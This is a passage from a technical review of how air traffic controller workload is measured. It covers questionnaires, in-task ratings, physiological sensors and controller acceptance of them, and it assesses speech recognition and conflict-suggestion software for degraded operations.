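| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1,090** |

The weighted score is 1,090 ÷ 15, or about 73. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings. That "raw" score would be lower here, at 57, mainly because the low physical rating counts as much as the others. Comparing a weighted score from one study with a raw score from another could therefore suggest a difference in workload that does not exist.

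It is unclear whether the weights are worth the trouble. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, about a tenth of them on air traffic control. In the 29 that compared the raw and weighted scores, the raw score was variously more, less or equally sensitive. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021), in *Weight watchers*, criticise the weighting method itself. Some of its limits follow from the arithmetic. No scale can win more than five of the 15 comparisons, so time pressure can never carry more than a third of the weight, even if a controller felt nothing else. A scale that loses every comparison gets no weight, even if it lost narrowly.

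In tests of decision support, the separate ratings are often more useful than the overall score. A tool that lowers time pressure but raises frustration may leave that score unchanged, and its designers need to know about both effects.

The questionnaire's main weakness is that controllers fill it in afterwards. A controller who has worked for an hour has to give one mark per scale to cover a quiet half hour, two frantic minutes and a slow recovery. The marks also depend on the previous run, since a moderately busy run feels easy after a terrible one. Hart found no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. A NASA-TLX score of 73 therefore does not mean that the controller was overloaded, and it cannot be compared with EUROCONTROL's 70%.

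Replaying a recording of the session can help with the timing problem. The researcher stops it after each segment and asks for ratings of that segment alone. NASA's manual reports that in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings collected this way correlated highly with ratings given at the time.

### Ratings during the task

Researchers can also ask for a quick rating while the controller works. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a prompt appears at regular intervals and the controller picks a number from 1 (very low workload) to 5 (very high). Researchers use the ratings as they are, plotting them over time or averaging them over a segment.

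The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT), which Earl Stein developed for the FAA in the 1980s, works similarly. A keypad beside the controller lights up or sounds a tone every few minutes, and the controller rates their workload by pressing a button on a longer scale, usually 1 to 7 or 1 to 10. The keypad also records the response time, which also indicates workload because busy people answer late.

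Both techniques can track changes in workload during a run, which a questionnaire at the end cannot do. However, they interrupt the controller every few minutes and produce coarse ratings. Two controllers may also mean different things by a rating of 4.

Missing answers are a bigger problem, because controllers are most likely to ignore a prompt when they are busiest. If the researcher drops the missed prompts, the average workload looks too low. If the researcher counts each one as the maximum, a controller who just didn't notice the tone looks overloaded. Even motivated people skip ratings. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) cites a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where participating researchers struggled to complete even short self-reports regularly.

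### Secondary tasks

Researchers can give the controller a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, to measure how much capacity the main job leaves. If the controller responds in 0.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 1.5 seconds while working traffic, the extra 0.9 seconds is the measure of workload. Researchers can repeat the measurement as often as they like.

Frank Durso and colleagues devised a measure of workload and situation awareness that resembles a real event in a control room. The controller receives a call offering a question about the traffic and accepts it when ready, with the radar display in view throughout. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time taken to answer indicates situation awareness.

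Measuring workload with an extra task only works if controllers put the traffic first and give the extra task whatever capacity is left. A controller who tries hard to do well at the extra task may neglect aircraft, and the measurement then creates some of the workload. If a controller ignores the extra task completely, the researcher can tell that the controller had no spare capacity, but not how overloaded they were.

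### Behaviour

Control rooms and simulators already record much of what controllers do. Researchers can use these logs to calculate the share of each minute a controller spends talking on the radio, the number of keyboard and mouse inputs, and the delay before the controller answers a pilot or accepts an aircraft from a neighboring sector. These measures can be collected continuously without interrupting the controller.

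Radio time and keyboard entries measure only visible work. A controller working out how to route four aircraft between two storm cells may say and type nothing for 20 seconds. Radio time also stops rising once the shared frequency is full, although the controller can keep getting busier. If the radio fails, transmissions that pilots can hear stop just as workload jumps.

Comparing workload with and without a tool requires particular care. If a controller sends an instruction by data link instead of by voice, radio time falls and inputs rise, but neither change shows whether the work got easier. Delays are also ambiguous, because good controllers deliberately let unimportant calls wait. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Ground-Truth Labeling and Prediction* that response times and error rates tend to be specific to one task and may not carry over to another.

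A clean separation record doesn't prove that workload was low, either, because controllers can draw on their spare capacity for a while.

### Brain, eyes and heart

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Software splits the signal into frequency bands and calculates the power in each. With more mental effort, theta activity (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) tends to rise at the front of the head, and alpha activity (8 to 12 cycles a second) tends to fall further back. The usual workload index divides one by the other:

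EEG workload index = frontal theta power ÷ parietal alpha power

If theta power rises from 4 to 6 units while alpha power falls from 8 to 6, the index (theta power divided by alpha power) doubles from 0.5 to 1. The software can update it every few seconds. Its absolute value means little because people's brain rhythms differ, so researchers compare each controller's index with that controller's baseline. Blinking, talking and clenching the jaw also produce electrical signals, often larger than the brain's, which the software has to remove.

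Eye trackers record a controller's gaze, blink rate and pupil size. People generally blink less when a visual task demands more of them and more when they are tired, so a tired, overloaded controller may blink at a normal rate. Pupils widen with effort, but they also respond to light, which makes their size hard to interpret in a room full of changing screens.

Heart rate tends to rise with demand, while the variation in the time between beats tends to fall. A watch or chest strap can record the pulse continuously, but calculating variability requires at least a minute of data. The signal is also not specific to workload. In *Air Traffic Controllers’ Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing*, Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues cite research linking heart rate and blood pressure both to stress and to traffic density in the sector.

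### How accurate the sensors are

Researchers often train a computer model to combine such signals and classify workload into levels such as low and high. Das and colleagues reviewed 75 of these studies from 2015 to 2025. Average accuracy was 85.6% across 44 studies that tested models on the same people whose data had trained them, and 80.3% across 13 studies that tested models on new people.

The two averages come from different sets of studies and tasks, so the modest drop between them is not a reliable estimate of how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar person. The best result with new people, nearly 99%, came from ten male volunteers doing a simple memory exercise. Changing the task can reduce accuracy much more than changing the person. One model classified workload correctly 95% of the time within a single level of difficulty, 72% across levels, and only 54% on a different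 task. This is discouraging for degraded operations, since controlling traffic without radar is arguably a different task from controlling it with radar.

In 41 of the 75 studies, researchers based the "true" workload on task difficulty or performance. A model trained on task difficulty learns to recognise taskload, and may do so very well but still miss a tired controller who can no longer cope with ordinary traffic.

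The European project CODA (Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant) provides a recent comparison with working controllers. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States* (Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues, 2026) reports on three controllers who worked in a simulated Spanish sector. Traffic rose from low to medium in one scenario and stayed high in the other. The controllers gave an ISA rating every three minutes and wore an eight-electrode EEG headset, and an eye tracker counted their blinks.

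The measures agreed only in part:

| Measure | Traffic rising from low to medium | Traffic steadily high |
|---|---|---|
| ISA rating | Followed the number of aircraft closely (correlation 0.95) | Crept up while traffic fell slightly (correlation −0.21, not significant) |
| Blinks | Fell as traffic rose for two controllers; some of the third's data were missing | No clear change |
| EEG workload index | Slight steady increase that did not follow changes in traffic | No common pattern |

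The second ISA correlation is less of a problem than it looks, because traffic barely varied in that scenario and left little for the ratings to correlate with. Cañas and colleagues suggest that workload rose because prolonged effort had tired the controllers. The ratings may therefore reflect fatigue, which a taskload model leaves out.

The blink result in steady traffic is harder to interpret. The researchers predicted no change because they expected workload to reduce blinking and fatigue to increase it. That may be right, but blinking would also have stayed the same if it had stopped responding to either.

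CODA was also trying to predict controllers' mental states before they occurred, so that software could offer help in time. Its model treats workload as a ratio:

predicted workload = mental resources demanded ÷ mental resources available

Demand is the number of flights, adjusted for traffic complexity. Available resources start at 1.3 times the sector's peak capacity and stay there for ten minutes. They then shrink with time and demand, to represent fatigue, and recover in easy periods. Stress temporarily raises them by 20% for a rapid increase in demand, 30% for sustained congestion and 40% for a sudden shock.

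Predictions of workload and fatigue matched the measurements reasonably well, while those of stress and vigilance (the ability to stay alert for rare events) were less accurate and changed too little over time. But the fatigue result rests largely on questionnaires that the controllers filled in before and after each run, because the EEG fatigue signal showed no clear pattern in the high-traffic scenario. The test of stress was also unclear, because stress is expected to rise in both scenarios in one passage of the preprint and in neither in another.

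Weak stress prediction matters a great deal when modelling equipment failures. Suppose the model puts demand at 20 and available resources at 26, a workload of 77%. If a shock raises resources by 40%, to about 36, predicted workload falls to 55% unless demand also rises. People often do perform better for a short time under pressure, so some increase is plausible. But if 40% is too high for a particular controller, the model will show spare capacity in the first minutes of a failure, when the controller may have none.

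CODA's reports disagree about how reliable EEG is. In a preprint, Cañas and colleagues found it too variable between people to calibrate a general model, and relied more on eye tracking and ratings. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, a presentation of the project's final results, reports that EEG assessed all the mental states reliably. Bonelli describes a validation with four controllers, so the two reports may cover different sessions. An EEG index can also track one person well without being comparable between people. The preprint's more cautious conclusion is safer for now, because the preprint shows data for each controller and Bonelli's presentation gives no accuracy figures.

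### Whether controllers will accept sensors

Servais and colleagues surveyed 174 French controllers, students and instructors in 2023 about devices that monitor the body. Respondents rated how acceptable each would be at work, from 0 to 100. The median was 65 for a smartwatch, 60 for an infrared camera that tracks the eyes from a distance, 20 for a chest belt and 5 for eye-tracking glasses. Brain-recording headsets, which the best-known workload index requires, averaged 6, and a webcam that estimates heart rate scored 0.

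Who could see the data mattered even more. The median was 100 if only the controllers could see their own data, 65 if the data went into an anonymous pool for improving tools, and 0 if a supervisor, a colleague or a safety investigator could see it. Some respondents feared that a sensor would reveal a heart condition and they would lose the medical certificate they need to work. Grzeszczuk, who has worked as a tower controller, and colleagues likewise warn that staff may expect employers to use monitoring to judge and remove them.

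Of the French respondents, 72% said such sensor recording would worsen their well-being at work, and one person expected it to improve. However, 78% would accept it in a temporary study. The survey covers only one country, and working controllers were split between strong acceptance and strong rejection, which the medians do not show. The results still suggest that sensors are a realistic option for simulator tests, but that controllers would be much less willing to accept them in daily operations, where a system that adapts to the controller's state would need them permanently.

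### What changes when equipment fails

Rating prompts become more intrusive and less informative during a failure. A controller who is collecting position reports by radio has to remember several at once, and may forget one when a prompt pops up. A short failure may also pass without a rating. If ISA prompts come every three minutes, a 90-second outage like those at Newark has an even chance of falling between two of them.

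Averages hide short peaks in the same way. Suppose equipment fails during the normal hour from the earlier example, when workload is 55%, with 12 aircraft in the sector. Each aircraft needs 32 seconds of extra attention once, and then the equipment recovers. The extra 384 seconds raise the hourly figure to only 66%, below EUROCONTROL's threshold. But if all that work falls in the first ten minutes, on top of the usual 330 seconds, the controller has 714 seconds of work to do in 600 seconds and cannot keep up.

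Controllers also change how they work to keep workload bearable. Jean-Claude Sperandio showed in the 1970s that French controllers planned for each aircraft individually in light traffic but switched to a uniform procedure for all of them when the load grew too high. Jonathan Histon and John Hansman later described a similar progression, from comparing aircraft pair by pair, to relying on standard routes, to diverting some flights onto less efficient routes. A sudden disruption can force controllers back to comparing pairs, the most demanding method, because the standard pattern no longer applies.

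Controllers may keep their workload steady by adjusting the service they give pilots, so workload ratings may barely change while the service gets worse. This can also hide a tool's benefit. If software frees some of a controller's time during a storm, the controller may spend it giving pilots shorter routes and report the same workload as before. A researcher who looks only at the rating would conclude that the tool had no effect.

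Stress makes physiological measures of workload harder to interpret. After a radar failure, a controller's heart rate rises both from the extra work and from alarm. A tool might calm the controller without removing any work, or the reverse, and researchers could not distinguish these effects from heart rate alone. EEG recordings are also likely to be noisier, because controllers talk and move more while sorting out the problem.

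### Which measures to combine

At the ICAO workshop, Payne advised starting with objective measures of workload and then refining them with subjective ones. This order also seems right for degraded operations, because logs keep recording when the controller is too busy to answer questions.

A test of decision support in a failure should record radio time, inputs, response delays and the number of aircraft in the sector throughout, and analyse them minute by minute from the moment the failure begins. It should also measure the service through separation between aircraft, delay, extra distance flown and the number of flights turned away. Without these service measures, researchers cannot tell whether a workload rating stayed steady because the tool helped or because the controller lowered the standard of service.

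Ratings are still essential, since only the controller knows how hard the work felt. ISA prompts are reasonable before the failure and after the controller has regained a stable picture of the traffic, but researchers should not use them in the first few minutes after the failure. Instead, they can replay the recording right after the run and ask the controller to rate each of those minutes. NASA-TLX can follow, with all six ratings reported separately and every run scored the same way, either weighted or raw. If researchers use weights, they should collect a new set for the failure. NASA's manual allows one set for versions of a task with similar sources of workload, but losing the radar may well change those sources.

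Remote eye tracking and a heart-rate watch are worth adding because they cause little disturbance and controllers mostly tolerate them, at least in studies. Their data should only support conclusions that the logs and ratings already point to. EEG is less certain to be useful. It might show a brief peak in workload that a controller later forgets or plays down, but only if researchers have also recorded the same controller in normal traffic and under stress without extra work, for comparison. Secondary tasks, such as responding to a flashing light, are best left out of the failure itself because a controller who has just lost the radar shouldn't have to do them.

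## Automatic data entry and speech recognition

Controllers spend much of their time recording decisions they have already made. After telling BAW123 to climb to 32,000 feet, the controller enters that height in its label, the small block of text beside the aircraft's symbol on the radar display. Conflict detection software needs the entry to predict where the aircraft will level off. *Better automatic speech recognition for safer air traffic control*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research results service, says that transcribing spoken instructions takes up to a third of controllers' time.

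Speech recognition software can fill in the label from what the controller says to the pilot. The controller has to check this record but does not have to evaluate any advice, because the software does not propose anything.

### From spoken words to a label entry

Suppose the controller says, "Speedbird one two three, climb flight level three two zero." Speedbird is British Airways' name on the radio, and flight level 320 means 32,000 feet. The software that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and its partners have tested works roughly as follows:

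1. The controller presses the transmit button, and speech-to-text software starts turning the sound into words while the controller is still talking.
2. A second program converts the words into a fixed format: callsign BAW123, command CLIMB, value 320, unit flight level. "Climb three twenty" produces almost the same entry, without the unit.
3. The software compares the callsign with a list of aircraft in the area, taken from radar and flight data. If the transcript is missing a digit but only one Speedbird flight nearby fits, it chooses that flight. According to DLRmagazine's *How speech recognition software can improve air traffic control*, DLR's system also uses radar, flight plan and weather data to predict which commands and values are likely for each aircraft.
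4. The new value appears in purple in BAW123's label, with buttons to accept or reject it.
5. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the software accepts the value.

The last step saves a click for almost every clearance. But if the controller overlooks a wrong value, it becomes the official record.

### What the simulations measured

In 2015, eight German and Austrian controllers tried an early version in a simulation of Düsseldorf's approach airspace. They spent about a third as much time maintaining labels as they did without it. They also guided aircraft along more efficient paths, saving about 60 litres of fuel per flight.

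DLR ran a more detailed trial in autumn 2022 with 12 controllers from Austro Control, Austria's air traffic control provider. They handled either 30 or 42 arrivals an hour at a simulated Vienna airport, in 35-minute runs. Each controller worked each traffic level twice, once with speech recognition and once entering everything by mouse.

The software got 3.1% of the words wrong. It extracted 92.1% of commands correctly and 2.8% incorrectly, and produced no entry for the rest. It identified the right callsign 97.8% of the time.

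*Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding for Radar Label Maintenance Support Increases Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2023) reported that the time spent on manual entry fell from 12,800 seconds to 405 over 14 hours of simulation, a factor of more than 30. The later journal article, *Safety and Workload Benefits of Automatic Speech Understanding for Radar Label Updates* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2024), gives 12,700 seconds instead of 12,800. It also includes the time controllers need to check the software's entries, which reduces the saving to "more than one third".

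The smaller saving is the better guide to workload. Entering clearances by mouse took about 15 minutes of every hour, so cutting that by a third would save 5 minutes, or about 8 seconds per arrival. In the earlier made-up example of an equipment failure, software had to save 14 seconds per aircraft for the sector to keep all its traffic. Automatic label filling might provide more than half of that saving if it worked as well during a failure as it did in Vienna's normal traffic.

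The workload results also favoured the tool, especially in heavy traffic:

| Measure | 30 arrivals an hour, mouse | 30 an hour, speech | 42 an hour, mouse | 42 an hour, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ISA rating (1 to 5) | 2.48 | 2.39 | 3.26 | 2.87 |
| Extra tasks solved in ten minutes | 34.3 | 47.8 | 19.9 | 34.2 |

The extra task was to say what colour a word was displayed in when the word named a different colour. With speech recognition, controllers handling 42 arrivals an hour solved as many of these as when they used a mouse and handled 30. By that measure, the tool freed as much capacity as removing 12 arrivals an hour. The benefit appears smaller in the ISA ratings, where controllers still rated 42 arrivals with the tool as harder than 30 without it.

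On NASA-TLX, the clearest reductions were in effort and physical demand. The drops in mental demand and time pressure were too small to rule out chance, so the tool may have reduced manual input more than mental work.

Vienna's controllers would probably gain less today than they did in the trial. Austro Control required them to enter every clearance during the simulation, which they do not normally do, so the mouse-only runs involved more manual entry than their real work.

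The tool also made the labels more complete. Using a mouse, controllers left out 380 of 6,317 entries and made 65 false ones. With speech recognition, 130 of 6,384 entries were missing and 68 were false. Omissions fell by about two thirds, but false entries were about as common as before, partly because controllers did not catch all of the software's mistakes.

### Accuracy outside the simulator

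Real radio traffic contains more accents, noise and informal speech than simulated traffic. HAAWAII, a European project that ended in 2022, used recordings from British and Icelandic control rooms. CORDIS's *Highly Automated Air Traffic Controller Workstations with Artificial Intelligence Integration* reports that the project's software got fewer than 3% of controllers' words wrong on new recordings from the same centres. To adapt the software, the developers had more than 20 hours of transcribed speech from each centre and many more hours without transcripts.

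Accuracy drops sharply without such local data. Wüstenbecker, Ohneiser and Kleinert (2026), in *Can YouTube Stream Recordings Improve Speech Recognition for Air Traffic Control?*, trained a small model on streams of hobbyists playing controllers and pilots online. It got 21.1% of the words wrong on a benchmark of real recordings, compared with 35.6% for previously published models. That is good progress for a model trained without manually transcribed real traffic, but its error rate is still about seven times the rate in the Vienna trial.

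A centre that buys the technology therefore has to adapt it and keep it up to date. DLR and the Swiss provider Skyguide have been using more than 4,000 transmissions from Zurich to test software trained for Vienna. *DLR--Skyguide Cooperation Speech Understanding Results for Skyguide Voice Recordings* (Helmke, Ohneiser and colleagues, 2025) focuses especially on new speakers and on adding the names of waypoints and airlines.

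*Process Model for Integration of Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2025) describes the technology as "about to enter operations". SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership, has announced that DLR licensed a version for use at airports. The 2025 and 2026 studies described here measure accuracy on recordings, so the evidence on workload still comes mainly from older simulations.

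### Checking pilots' readbacks

The same software can compare the pilot's readback with the controller's instruction. If the controller clears a flight to descend to flight level 100 and the pilot repeats "one one zero", the software can display a warning.

It is unclear how many such errors controllers miss. *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII* (Jameel and Helmke, 2023) estimates that 1% to 4% of readbacks contain an error and that 40% to 60% of these errors go unnoticed. Earlier research cited in *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert et al., 2021) found that en route controllers caught 90% of errors, tower controllers 63% and approach controllers 50%.

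The software converts both transmissions into the fixed format and compares callsigns, commands and values. A word-by-word comparison would not work, because "nineteen eight" and "one one nine decimal eight" can mean the same radio frequency. The software first has to identify who is speaking. *Robust Air Traffic Control Speaker Role Classification through Combined Speaker Embeddings* (Wüstenbecker, Helmke and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses both the sound of the voice and the content of the message, and that achieved 99% precision and 96% recall on operational recordings.

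Pilots' speech is harder to recognise than controllers' because pilots abbreviate more. About a quarter of real readbacks, and 42% of the wrong ones, have a missing or incomplete callsign. The software must also give the controller time to react. In the HAAWAII design, a possible error first produces a yellow warning, which turns red only if the controller has not corrected the pilot within a few seconds.

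False alarms are the main obstacle. Helmke and colleagues wrote in 2021 that controllers would probably start ignoring the warnings if too many were false. The project aimed to detect at least half of the errors, with no more than 10% of alarms false. It detected 82% of the errors, but CORDIS reports that 67% of the alarms were false.

The cost of this depends on how many errors the controller would have missed. Suppose pilots make 40 errors in 2,000 exchanges, a rate of 2%, and the software is equally good at detecting the errors controllers catch and the ones they miss:

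| | En route | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the controller misses | 4 | 20 |
| Missed errors the software catches | about 3 | about 16 |
| False alarms | about 67 | about 67 |

An en route controller would deal with about 20 false alarms for each extra error caught, and an approach controller with about four. Four may be a reasonable trade, since one missed altitude can lead to a conflict, but 20 would be hard to justify for a controller who is already overloaded.

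Results look much better in a proof-of-concept trial with six Icelandic controllers, where the software detected 80% of errors with a false alarm rate of 11%. But the participants made errors on purpose, and when errors are more common than in real traffic, a larger share of the alarms will be correct even if the software is no better.

Large language models may be better at judging which readback differences matter. In one example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot read back heading 330 as "30" and flight number 118 as 1118. A simpler program accepted the readback, but the language model rejected it. In another, the language model correctly accepted a differently worded readback that the simpler program had marked as wrong. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) also illustrates its readback checks with individual cases. Such examples cannot show how many false alarms a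 controller would face during a shift.

HAAWAII called for more real examples of errors and for research into what helps controllers, and suggested using the software for offline analysis in the meantime.

### Speech recognition in degraded operations

No published trial appears to have tested automatic label filling or readback checking with controllers during a radar failure, a radio failure or a severe storm. The Vienna simulation contained only arrivals, with no weather restrictions or emergencies. The argument for using these tools in degraded operations therefore depends on how they perform when individual problems occur.

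In the Vienna trial, the share of commands recognised correctly fell only slightly in heavier traffic, from 92.7% with 30 arrivals an hour to 91.7% with 42. However, word error rates for individual controllers ranged from 0.7% to 8.2%, and a controller dealing with an emergency is likely to depart further from standard phrases than one handling a steady stream of arrivals. Even in normal work, fewer than 20% of controllers' transmissions follow the standard phrases exactly, according to research cited by Helmke and colleagues.

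A Spanish simulation came closer to difficult operating conditions. *Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding in Air Traffic Management* (2023) describes a tool that briefly circles an aircraft on the radar display when someone says its callsign. One exercise deliberately included rapid calls from different pilots and overlapping transmissions. The simulation involved only two controllers over two days, so it was too small to measure how much these conditions reduced accuracy.

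Small transcription errors can cause large errors in the commands extracted from speech. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tested how well language models extract commands, using a score that weights dangerous mistakes more heavily. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, scored 0.45 on clean transcripts but between 0.01 and 0.07 on transcripts produced by general-purpose speech recognition. It often still recognised the command type but lost the callsign or runway. Newer models and recognisers adapted to air traffic control should do better, but one wrong digit can still make an entry useless.

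Radio noise should affect readback checking more than label filling, because the software can take the controller's voice directly from the headset, but the pilot's voice arrives over the radio.

Losing the list of nearby aircraft is a more serious problem for label filling. When researchers reprocessed the Vienna recordings without it, the share of commands recognised correctly fell from 92.1% to 66.9%, and the share recognised incorrectly rose from 2.8% to 22.1%. The controllers gave about 450 commands an hour, so this would mean roughly 100 wrong entries an hour instead of 13. A controller who has just lost the radar would have to find and correct each one within ten seconds, before the software accepted it. A real radar failure might be less damaging, because the centre would probably still have flight plans and could keep the last good list.

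Storms can also make the list incomplete. The Spanish developers chose the short list of flights relevant to the sector, and recognised that it might omit aircraft that weather diverts at the last minute. Their tool highlights an aircraft only if it recognises the complete callsign and finds it on the list. This rule misses more aircraft than DLR's approach of choosing the most plausible one, but it should produce fewer false matches when the data are poor.

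If the radio transmitter fails, the software can still record that BAW123 has clearance to 32,000 feet, although the pilot never heard the instruction. A warning about the missing readback would help, but in one case that Helmke and colleagues described in 2021, the software cancels the warning if the pilot also fails to answer a repeated instruction. During a radio failure, the controller needs to notice that continued silence.

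Speech recognition has an advantage over data link in a storm because it can still save controllers typing, by filling in labels, when they go back to giving instructions by voice.

Automatic entry may also help controllers before a failure begins. The Vienna trial suggests that it leaves fewer gaps in the record of assigned heights and headings, which controllers need if the radar fails. However, typing a clearance might help a controller remember it, so automatic entry could in principle weaken the mental picture that controllers rely on during a failure. The Vienna controllers reported slightly better situation awareness with the tool, but the trial did not test how much they remembered without the display.

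## Conflict and route suggestions

Unlike speech recognition, which records decisions the controller has already made, suggestion software proposes decisions, such as stopping BAW123's climb at 32,000 feet or turning AEU666 behind it. The controller doesn't have to find a solution but does have to check the suggested one, and checking it is hardest during a storm or an equipment failure.

### From prediction to suggestion

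The software first predicts where every aircraft will fly, using its position, speed, cleared route and height, the forecast wind, and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs. It then compares the predicted paths in pairs. If two aircraft fly straight at constant speed, simple geometry gives the moment when they are closest horizontally:

time to closest approach = −(r · v) ÷ (v · v)

Here r is one aircraft's position relative to the other, and v is its relative velocity. The dot means multiplying the east–west parts, multiplying the north–south parts and adding the two results.

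Suppose BAW123 is 40 nautical miles south of the point where the tracks cross, flying north at 8 miles a minute. AEU666 is 44 miles west of that point, flying east at the same speed. Then r is (−44, 40), v is (8, −8), and the time to closest approach is 672 ÷ 128, or 5.25 minutes. The aircraft will then be 2.8 miles apart, so they need 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

Whether the two aircraft will have enough separation depends on how fast BAW123 climbs. If it climbs from 28,000 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, it will be at 33,250 feet when the two are closest, only 250 feet above AEU666. At 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 2,875 feet above AEU666 at that point, and there will be no conflict. The software may not have BAW123's weight or the speed its pilot has chosen, and either can change the climb rate by 500 feet a minute.

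Next, the software generates candidate solutions and tests each one against all the other traffic. Three candidates here might be:

| Candidate | If the predicted climb rate is wrong | If the radio then fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop BAW123 at 32,000 feet | Still safe | Still safe | A later climb and a second instruction |
| Turn AEU666 right, behind BAW123 | Still safe if the turn is large enough | AEU666 may continue off its route | Extra distance and a second instruction |
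| Tell BAW123 to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more | Unsafe if the aircraft cannot keep it up | Safe only while it keeps the rate | Very little |

The third candidate ranks first if the designers rank by fuel and delay, but the first candidate does if they give most weight to whether the solution would still work after a failure, which is also the habit NATS teaches its trainees. A tool for degraded operations should use the second ranking, even though its suggestions will look slightly wasteful on a normal day.

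The software can show the controller one suggestion or several. Showing several gives the controller a better chance of finding an acceptable one, but they take longer to read and each takes time to check.

### Rules, optimisation and learning

Developers generate and rank candidate suggestions in different ways. Project Bluebird, a British research project involving NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built several "agents", programs that can control simulated traffic on their own. They could also supply suggestions to a human controller.

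A rule-based agent applies tactics that experts have written down. An earlier Bluebird agent of this kind reacts to each conflict with a standard manoeuvre and looks only a short way ahead. It is fast, and controllers can easily follow its reasoning, but a manoeuvre that solves one conflict can create a worse one later.

An optimiser scores every possible plan, perhaps on delay, extra distance and the number of instructions, and searches for the best-scoring plan that keeps all the aircraft apart. With headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 available levels, one aircraft has 1,440 combinations of heading and level, and two aircraft have about two million. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) write in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* that optimisers often struggle to finish in time in busy sectors, and that the resulting paths can look erratic to controllers and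 be hard to express in standard radio phrases. Controllers would take longer to check a path with either of these problems.

Other agents learn by reinforcement. They control simulated traffic repeatedly, and training strengthens the choices that earn a high score. Nobody can easily trace why such an agent chose a particular turn. It may also issue a stream of tiny heading changes, which would be useless over voice radio. Ben Carvell and colleagues have reduced this second problem by combining the small changes into single instructions. Language models are a newer option. In 2024, Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun reported that their best language-model agent solved almost all of 120 simulated conflicts with no human controller involved.

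Kent and colleagues' own design, Agent Mallard, uses rules to propose solutions and simulation to test them. It repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

1. It gives each aircraft an efficient plan that ignores the other traffic, then simulates up to an hour of flight for every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes.
2. It repeats the simulation with different winds, slow pilot responses, and 15 minutes in which nobody can reach the aircraft by radio.
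3. It takes the earliest conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, relative heading and relative speed, which gives 36 classes.
4. It looks up a ranked list of tactics for that class. For one aircraft catching up with another, the list starts with speed control or a temporary sideways shift.
5. It inserts the first tactic into the plans and simulates the whole sector again. If a new conflict appears, it tries to solve that too, up to three solutions deep, and then backtracks and tries the next tactic.
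6. It accepts the first complete plan that is safe for everyone. If it finds none, it falls back on cautious vertical separation.

These limits help keep the search manageable. With six tactics per conflict, a search three levels deep has at most 216 combinations. Mallard also cannot reverse an earlier decision, such as a shift to the right, until the aircraft have passed each other. It may therefore miss a slightly shorter route, which is an acceptable tradeoff for a plan that a controller can recognise.

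Mallard's instructions depend on conditions instead of clock times. "Resume the route when the aircraft are more than 5 miles apart" remains valid if the wind delays one of them, whereas "resume at 14:23" may not.

The loss-of-radio test makes this design attractive for degraded operations, but its other main simplification, the use of fixed lanes, is less suitable. Mallard works in airspace where aircraft follow satellite-guided lanes, with 7 nautical miles between the left and right lanes of a route. If aircraft stay within 1 mile of their lanes, those in the left lane remain at least 5 miles from those in the right. Aircraft may not stay that close to their lanes when there is interference with satellite navigation, and a thunderstorm may close both lanes. In either case, the controller would need to use freely chosen headings, which the lanes were meant to replace.

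### When a suggestion saves time

A simple break-even rule helps to show what a suggestion has to achieve. It is illustrative, and the numbers below do not come from an experiment. A suggestion saves time when:

reading time + checking time < acceptance rate × time to solve the problem unaided

An acceptable suggestion spares the controller from solving the problem. But the controller has to read and check every suggestion, and after rejecting one, still has to solve the whole problem.

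| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time to solve unaided | 30 s | 30 s |
| Reading | 3 s | 3 s |
| Checking | 12 s | 22 s |
| Accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Solving time avoided, on average | 27 s | 18 s |
| Net effect | Saves 12 s | Costs 7 s |

In the first case, the tool would break even if controllers accepted only half of its suggestions. In the second, they would have to accept 83%. If checking a suggestion takes as long as solving the problem without it, the tool would not save time at any acceptance rate.

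The rule also depends on timing. A suggestion that arrives after the controller has decided what to do about BAW123 saves no solving time and only adds work. Skilled controllers often recognise a solution almost as soon as they see the problem, so routine conflicts are a poor place to use suggestions.

In degraded operations, such as during a storm, problems are harder to solve, so each accepted suggestion saves more time. But suggestions also take longer to check, and the acceptance rate falls if pilots refuse the proposed turns. If a problem takes 60 seconds to solve in these conditions, a suggestion takes 3 seconds to read and 30 to check, and the controller accepts 60% of suggestions, the tool saves only 3 seconds per suggestion on average. If doubts about the radar data add another 10 seconds of checking, the tool adds 7 seconds of work per suggestion.

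Even in the favourable case, the time saved over a whole hour is modest. In the earlier hypothetical equipment failure, software had to save 14 seconds for each of 30 aircraft, or 420 seconds in all, for the sector to keep its traffic. Saving 12 seconds on each of the eight conflicts comes to 96 seconds, less than a quarter of that. Adding the 8 seconds per aircraft suggested by the Vienna trial of automatic label filling brings the total to 336 seconds, which is still 84 seconds short.

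Time is only part of workload. A suggestion that saves no time might still spare the controller some difficult mental arithmetic or reveal a conflict the controller had missed. Even a suggestion that saves time could increase workload, because checking an unfamiliar plan may be more tiring than carrying out a familiar one.

### More tools, harder work

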